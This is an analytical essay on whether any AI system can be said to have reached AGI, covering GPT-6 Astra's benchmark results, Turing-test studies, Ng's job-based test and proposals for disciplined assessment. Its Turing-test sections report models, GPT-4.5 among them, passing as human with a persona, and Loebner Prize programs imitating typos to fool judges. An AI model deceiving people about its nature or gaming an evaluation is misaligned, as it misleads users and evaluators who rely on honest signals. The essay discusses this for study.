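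The percentages also come from tests of very different difficulty. On the public environments of ARC-AGI-3, people succeeded in only 42% of attempts. OpenAI lists no human score for AutomationBench, so we cannot tell whether Astra's 41.4% is poor or excellent. That score does show that Astra would fail most of the AutomationBench tasks if nobody checked its work, which matters because the charter requires high autonomy.

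OpenAI has a more relevant test for the charter's definition, a benchmark of economically valuable work called GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials. Anyone applying the charter's definition therefore lacks the most obvious evidence, though the omission does not prove that Astra did badly.

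Benchmark scores also make it hard to single out Astra. OpenAI's own page lists scores of 61.2 for Astra, 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 62.1 for the older Claude Fable 5 on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Anyone who infers AGI from general benchmark performance should therefore date its arrival to June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, or earlier. Brockman could answer that Astra's ability to use a computer made the difference, since he considers this its main advance. A model that can operate ordinary software no longer needs a special connection to each program. Axios reports demonstrations in which Astra formatted a contract and built a three-dimensional game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

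The mathematical results are easier to assess. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann reduced the bound to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. Most people with general intelligence could never do this, so the result is strong evidence of Astra's level in mathematics but little evidence of the breadth of its abilities.

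### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and it did not choose one itself.

Many of the proposed tests had no result for Astra. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can produce something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Other tests involve the physical world, such as the coffee test, which Scientific American says people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Society also lists research on household robots, self-driving cars and automated laboratories.

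Whether the missing physical tests count against Astra depends on the definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues do not think general intelligence needs a body, so they would consider a failure to make coffee irrelevant. Such a failure would be harder to dismiss for someone whose definition requires AGI to do most human jobs.

The Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form a computer could check and verified it. The discovery is therefore evidence about what OpenAI's models can do together, but Astra should be credited only with converting and verifying the proof.

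### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The comparison includes ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage, who is optimistic about AI progress, had already left OpenAI when they made the bet. The odds were ten to one, and both agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

Some of the tasks are fairly ordinary, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours, but three are exceptional: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. There are only seven other tasks, so a system must complete at least one of these three to reach eight. Roytburg presents the list as concrete examples of what a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any well-educated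 adult could write an Oscar-winning screenplay. One reader of the bet objected that these three tasks verge on superintelligence.

The objection is right if the list is supposed to state what AGI requires. But something can be strong evidence of generality without being required for it. An Olympic gold medal in the decathlon is excellent evidence of all-round athletic ability, yet many good all-round athletes will never win one. Marcus can use the list to say that Astra has not provided this evidence, but he would need a further argument to conclude that Astra is not AGI.

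Astra's record is relevant to some of the tasks, but it doesn't establish whether Astra could do them. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games, so a nearly perfect score makes it more likely that Astra could master a commercial video game, though such a game would be longer and more complicated. The Navier–Stokes proof might count as a discovery of the required calibre, but the credit would belong mainly to the stronger model.

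In remarks that gleem posted on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that multiple reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance". He was also pleased that it builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had long recommended. ARC Prize had found that Astra invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game and used it to plan several moves ahead.

### Facts and words

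Much of the argument about Astra is over the word "AGI". Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question by corporate fiat. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but accepts that AGI has arrived. It criticises Marcus for helping to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then turning to his own ten tasks, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence. The tasks came before that definition, so Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra. But Forrester is right that the two standards differ, and Marcus, who has a bet that depends on the tasks, should say which one he is applying.

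Johnson does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition or measure is stable enough to support that judgement. If she is right, no one can establish that Astra is *not* AGI either. Her argument is a good reason to reject Huang's confidence, but it supports withholding judgement more than denying that Astra is AGI.

Walsh says he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Researchers could test this prediction by giving both the same tasks. He is probably right, but what follows depends on how many such tasks there are and how much they matter. Regular failures to remember instructions or notice obvious mistakes would be a serious objection.

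Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also denies that anyone has achieved AGI. He told Roytburg that he asked an AI model to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and that it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. His example is about autonomy, which the charter requires. But he used GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, so the example is weak evidence about Astra.

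Halperin's other argument is about financial markets. He thinks share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too many things at once; Nvidia's shares fell by 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post. He prefers real interest rates, which exclude inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise real rates by about one point, so if investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would rise to near 10%. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little.

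He also cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields tend to fall by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests disappointment. But yields would also fall if new models frightened investors into buying safe government bonds, a reaction he mentions.

Interest rates can show only what investors expect AI to do to the economy. That is relevant to the charter's definition, but someone who defines AGI by the ability to learn could accept all of Halperin's evidence and still think Astra qualifies. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom 吴 cites, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find a turning point, even in hindsight.

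## Whether deciding what counts as AGI takes judgement

If no measurement shows when AGI has arrived, someone may have to decide whether a system qualifies. The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, already relies on a person's verdict.

### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man pretends to be the woman. Turing then asked whether a computer could play the man's part well enough. In the version most researchers now use, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

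Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and wanted to replace it. He also thought it absurd to answer it by surveying how people use the words. He predicted that by around the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was not his criterion, though writers often treat it as a pass mark. In 1952 he added that a considerable proportion of a jury, who should not be experts on machines, must be "taken in by the pretence". Whether a machine passes therefore depends partly on who is on the jury.

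### GPT-4.5 and its interrogators

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from an online panel. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was human, how sure they were and why.

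Some of the models received only background information, such as recent news, and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a second experiment with 15-minute conversations. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

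| | Five minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, served as a control. If the interrogators had been guessing, they would have picked every system, including ELIZA, about half the time. They usually recognised ELIZA, so they could spot a poor imitation. Tripling the length of the conversation did not help them identify better imitations. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finnish, so the result is not limited to English.

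The persona makes it hard to treat these figures as measurements of intelligence, because GPT-4.5 was presumably just as intelligent without it, yet scored 37 points lower. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that although superficial mistakes can make a model fail, superficial tricks are not enough to make it pass, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This is a fair defence of GPT-4.5's skill at conversation but a weaker one of the breadth of its abilities, because interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

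The interrogators' reasons were also often unrelated to intelligence. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. Others correctly identified the person because the person didn't know something an AI would have known. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". But GPT-4.5 beat real people, so the test is better described as measuring how well a participant matches the interrogators' idea of how a person types.

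### Credulous and incredulous judges

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2026) defends Turing in *Has AI Succeeded?* by arguing that the Turing test describes how people come to treat something as intelligent, and was never meant to reveal what intelligence is. He compares it to a televised cooking competition, where the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as the food. A judge who hates blue cheese may give a low mark to a good dish that contains it.

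Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of judge. A credulous judge has a friendly conversation and notices nothing wrong. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses and compares the machine with an ideally intelligent person. Rapaport thinks language models have passed with the general public but not with the experts. Turing had predicted that both "the use of words" and "general educated opinion" would change by the end of the twentieth century, and Rapaport thinks only the first clearly has.

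Rapaport lists 18 things that an incredulous judge might look for, including asking questions out of real curiosity, acting without a prompt, remembering earlier conversations and caring about truth. In a footnote he says that a system need not have all of them, or any of them to the highest degree, which makes the list look like a cluster account. Elsewhere he calls them necessary components of intelligence. A model that lacked curiosity could still qualify under a cluster account, but not if every item is necessary. Some of his verdicts are also out of date. He wrote in January 2026 that there was no evidence language models could make plans of their own, but ARC Prize later found GPT-6 Astra planning several moves ahead in unfamiliar games.

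Rapaport advises judges to lean towards incredulity, mainly because models' answers are not trustworthy. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged two men with the same name and described him as an actor, comedian and professor of technology policy. Such errors are a good reason to check a model's answers, but a weaker reason to deny that the model is intelligent, since a person can be both intelligent and untrustworthy, as a skilled con man is.

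### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) keeps the judge from Turing's test but has the judge decide whether a machine can work as well as a skilled person. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person would.

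Ng leaves the design of the test to a judge because developers end up tuning their models to any test set fixed in advance, and because a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He also wants to stop rewarding deception. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's game, programs did better if they imitated human typing errors.

Ng's test measures whether a system can learn a job over several days and then do it, which most benchmarks omit. But it leaves much for the judges to decide. Ng does not specify how many jobs a system must do, and one that succeeds in the call centre might fail as a bookkeeper. The more jobs the judges set, the further the standard rises above what any one skilled person can do. Ng says his test fits what the public means by AGI, but according to Todd's figures only about 10% of the public know what the letters stand for.

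### Can a fixed test replace the judge?

Some people would prefer a test for AGI that requires no judgement. A fixed test treats every company alike, anyone can check the result, and nobody can move the pass mark after seeing who passed. Research on prediction also gives reason to distrust expert judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as which prisoners would reoffend, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every study, partly because a formula always gives the same answer when given the same facts.

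Researchers could show that the formula was better than the clinician by checking which prisoners reoffended, but no later event shows whether a system "really was" AGI. We can check whether a test predicts success at office work or scientific research, but someone still has to decide whether that is the success that matters.

Those who think judgement is unavoidable argue mainly that people have to choose the test. The designers of every test battery had to decide which abilities to include, how to weight them and whom to compare the system with, and two equally careful designs can give different results. We can conclude from a score of 90% that a system is AGI only if we have already accepted the test as a good one.

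The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that every verdict needs fresh judgement. Legislators use judgement when they set a voting age, and afterwards a clerk can apply the rule by reading a date of birth. People could likewise argue about a test for AGI once, adopt it and then run it. But AI systems keep passing tests in ways that the tests' designers did not foresee, as chess programs did. A clerk rarely meets a voter whose age is disputed, whereas someone running a test for AGI may well meet a system that passes although nearly everyone agrees it should not, and will then have to decide whether to follow the test or the general opinion.

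### Dropping the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people should stop using the term AGI. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at its centre. When AI could only filter spam or read postcodes, the term was clear enough as a label for something far more capable. Now the best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term misleads people who understand it differently.

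The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a similar point about vague destinations. Travellers a hundred miles away can all point to the Alps, but once they reach the foothills, they may disagree about whether they are in the Alps yet, even if they have the same map.

Toner adds that the disagreement could have been brief. If machines had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Their abilities have turned out to be very uneven, so they may meet the first definition years before the last.

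She proposes replacing the term "AGI" with the specific milestone the speaker has in mind. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about unemployment could talk about AI that is as adaptable as people. She also suggests AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or has moral status. For AI far beyond today's, she would keep "superintelligence", which she considers fuzzy too, but useful because it is still far enough away. One of her readers replied that bad definitions of that word are already spreading.

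These replacements differ in how much they help. Whether AI can keep its own power stations and chip factories running is close to a question of fact. "As adaptable as humans" still leaves open which humans and which tasks. People disagree about consciousness at least as much as about intelligence. Even so, a speaker who names a milestone has to say why it matters, and listeners can then see what evidence would be relevant. For forecasts and laws, that seems a clear improvement. But naming a milestone does not answer people who want to know whether machines have the general intelligence that people have. They would ask the same question in other words if the term "AGI" disappeared.

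### A word that describes and praises

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone cruel describes what they do and condemns it, and calling behaviour intelligent likewise says that it is good in some way. On this view, deciding whether a system is AGI takes judgement about values as well as evidence, and people lack an agreed definition because their values conflict.

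Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value choices in definitions that look technical. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to measure than mental ones. Morris and colleagues meant the scheme to give researchers a neutral common vocabulary, but they also wanted it to include tasks that people value for reasons other than money, even if these are harder to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard such choices as flaws, but they object to people presenting them as purely technical and want the public to have a say in them.

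In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described an extreme form of this kind of dispute. He argued that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are essentially contested, meaning that competent people go on disagreeing about how to apply them and no evidence or argument ends the dispute. Applying such a concept to something praises it, and the concept has several parts that people can rank differently and is open to revision as circumstances change. Gallie compared it to a championship in which teams play in different styles and the title goes to whichever plays best, so each team's supporters also promote their own idea of good play. People who value efficient learning and people who value useful work could argue about AGI in much the same way.

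Gallie also thought that the rivals must trace their concept back to a shared example. For general intelligence, that example might be human beings, although Alison Gopnik would reject this choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions. It relies only on his prediction that more evidence about machines will not end the dispute by itself.

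Evaluative words can still have clear cases. Torturing a child for amusement is cruel, and a person with advanced heart failure is not healthy. A pocket calculator is not generally intelligent under any reasonable set of values. Values may explain why people disagree about a borderline system, but they do not make every verdict a matter of preference. People can also recognise an ability they don't admire. For example, someone who thinks chess is a waste of time can see that Garry Kasparov plays it well.

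Conflicting values don't explain all the disagreement either. Højer and colleagues surveyed students and senior researchers, who largely shared their criteria for intelligence but disagreed about the machines. Disputes about words can also fade without anyone winning. Rapaport notes that in Turing's 1936 paper, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. By 1950 Turing was distinguishing human computers from digital ones, and today hardly anyone uses the word for a person. The meaning of "intelligent" might change in the same way, though the word is more flattering than "computer", so people may be less willing to apply it to machines.

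### Making judgement more disciplined

Judges in other fields reduce bias and carelessness without reducing every decision to a formula, and assessors of AGI could borrow their methods.

One safeguard is to state the criteria before seeing the results. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a convenient meaning of "pass" afterwards. This keeps both sceptics and companies from changing the standard to suit the outcome. Ng's worry about tuning applies to the test questions, so assessors can address it by keeping the questions secret while publishing the criteria and scoring rules.

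Another is blind assessment. Assessors who do not know which company built a system, or whether a piece of work came from a person, cannot favour a company or mark work down because a machine produced it. Turing's game has this feature. But blinding also hides how a system produces its answers, which Tim Maudlin considers relevant. The assessors could judge the work blind, then examine the mechanism, and record both verdicts.

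Assessors can also measure how far they agree. Suppose two of them judge 100 systems separately and give the same verdict on 80. If each says "AGI" half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance can matter a great deal. If each assessor says "not AGI" 90% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 82 of 100 systems by chance, so agreement on 80 gives a kappa of about −0.11. Despite agreeing on 80% of the systems, the assessors have shown no shared ability to tell them apart.

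Low agreement among assessors suggests that the criteria are unclear or that the assessors understand them differently. But assessors can also agree and be wrong. In the five-minute Turing tests, 73% of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 with its persona wrongly identified it as human.

### What holds on every acceptable reading

Disciplined assessors may still disagree because the word "AGI" is vague. Under supervaluation, a method that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, a claim is settled as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, settled as false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise unsettled.

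Suppose that a system is AGI if it reaches the level of an ordinary adult in at least a certain number of ten abilities, and that any minimum from seven to ten is acceptable. A system that reaches this level in all ten is AGI whichever minimum we choose, and a calculator never is. A system that reaches it in eight is AGI if the minimum is seven or eight but not if it is nine or ten, so its status is unsettled. We can still be certain that if this system is AGI, so is one with the same eight abilities and a ninth. Chen and colleagues, who decline to set a threshold, could use this method to explain how some verdicts can be certain without one.

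Deciding which versions of the definition are acceptable takes judgement. If we admit Edward Feser's view that computers can only simulate intelligence, no computer can be a settled case of AGI. If we also admit very permissive definitions, almost nothing is settled either way. But the choice is not arbitrary. We can narrow the dispute by ruling out any version that excludes most adults or includes the calculator. A company that wants to announce AGI would then have to show that its system qualifies on every remaining version, not just the one it prefers.

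Mixing definitions of AGI that answer different questions would be a mistake. An economist may need to know whether machines can replace most workers, while a psychologist may need to know how machines learn. If their two definitions give different answers, reporting both is clearer than calling the matter unsettled.

### A framework for adjudicating claims

In June 2026 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposed a procedure for assessing definitions of AGI. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, marks each definition low, partial or high on five criteria, with no total score. The criteria are whether the definition yields a test that competent people could agree on, requires breadth, states what role autonomy plays, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time.

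| | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

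A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who may change it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether anyone can appeal, and who gains from a particular verdict. This lets readers see whether an author has a stake in the outcome, though that does not make the definition false. The audit would have been useful for the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned.

Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passes if beating people at a favourable set of tasks is enough. It fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but requires it to match that adult across all ten abilities. A listener may accept the claim because the standard sounds demanding, without noticing that "many tasks" is a much easier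 requirement. This diagnosis is useful whichever models one considers, but the verdicts depend on evidence from 2024 and 2025, including a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and models have since scored close to 100% on that benchmark's successor.

The lowest-scoring definition is one that Aguilera Briones wrote to represent a common way of talking. A defender of the same idea could have worded it more carefully and scored better. The framework also assumes that the goal is a public verdict that independent judges can share. The paper acknowledges that a regulator who wants early warning of danger might reasonably accept more false alarms, and so judge the definitions differently.

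Nobody else has yet applied the criteria, so it is not known whether two assessors would give the same marks, though this would be easy to test. The table contains 25 marks, of which eight are high, 13 partial and four low. If a second assessor gave the same number of each mark but placed them at random, the two would agree on about 40% of the table. Agreement on 20 of the 25 would therefore give a kappa of about 0.67. If assessors working separately agreed much less than that, the procedure would have moved the dispute from the word "AGI" to words such as "broad" and "stable".
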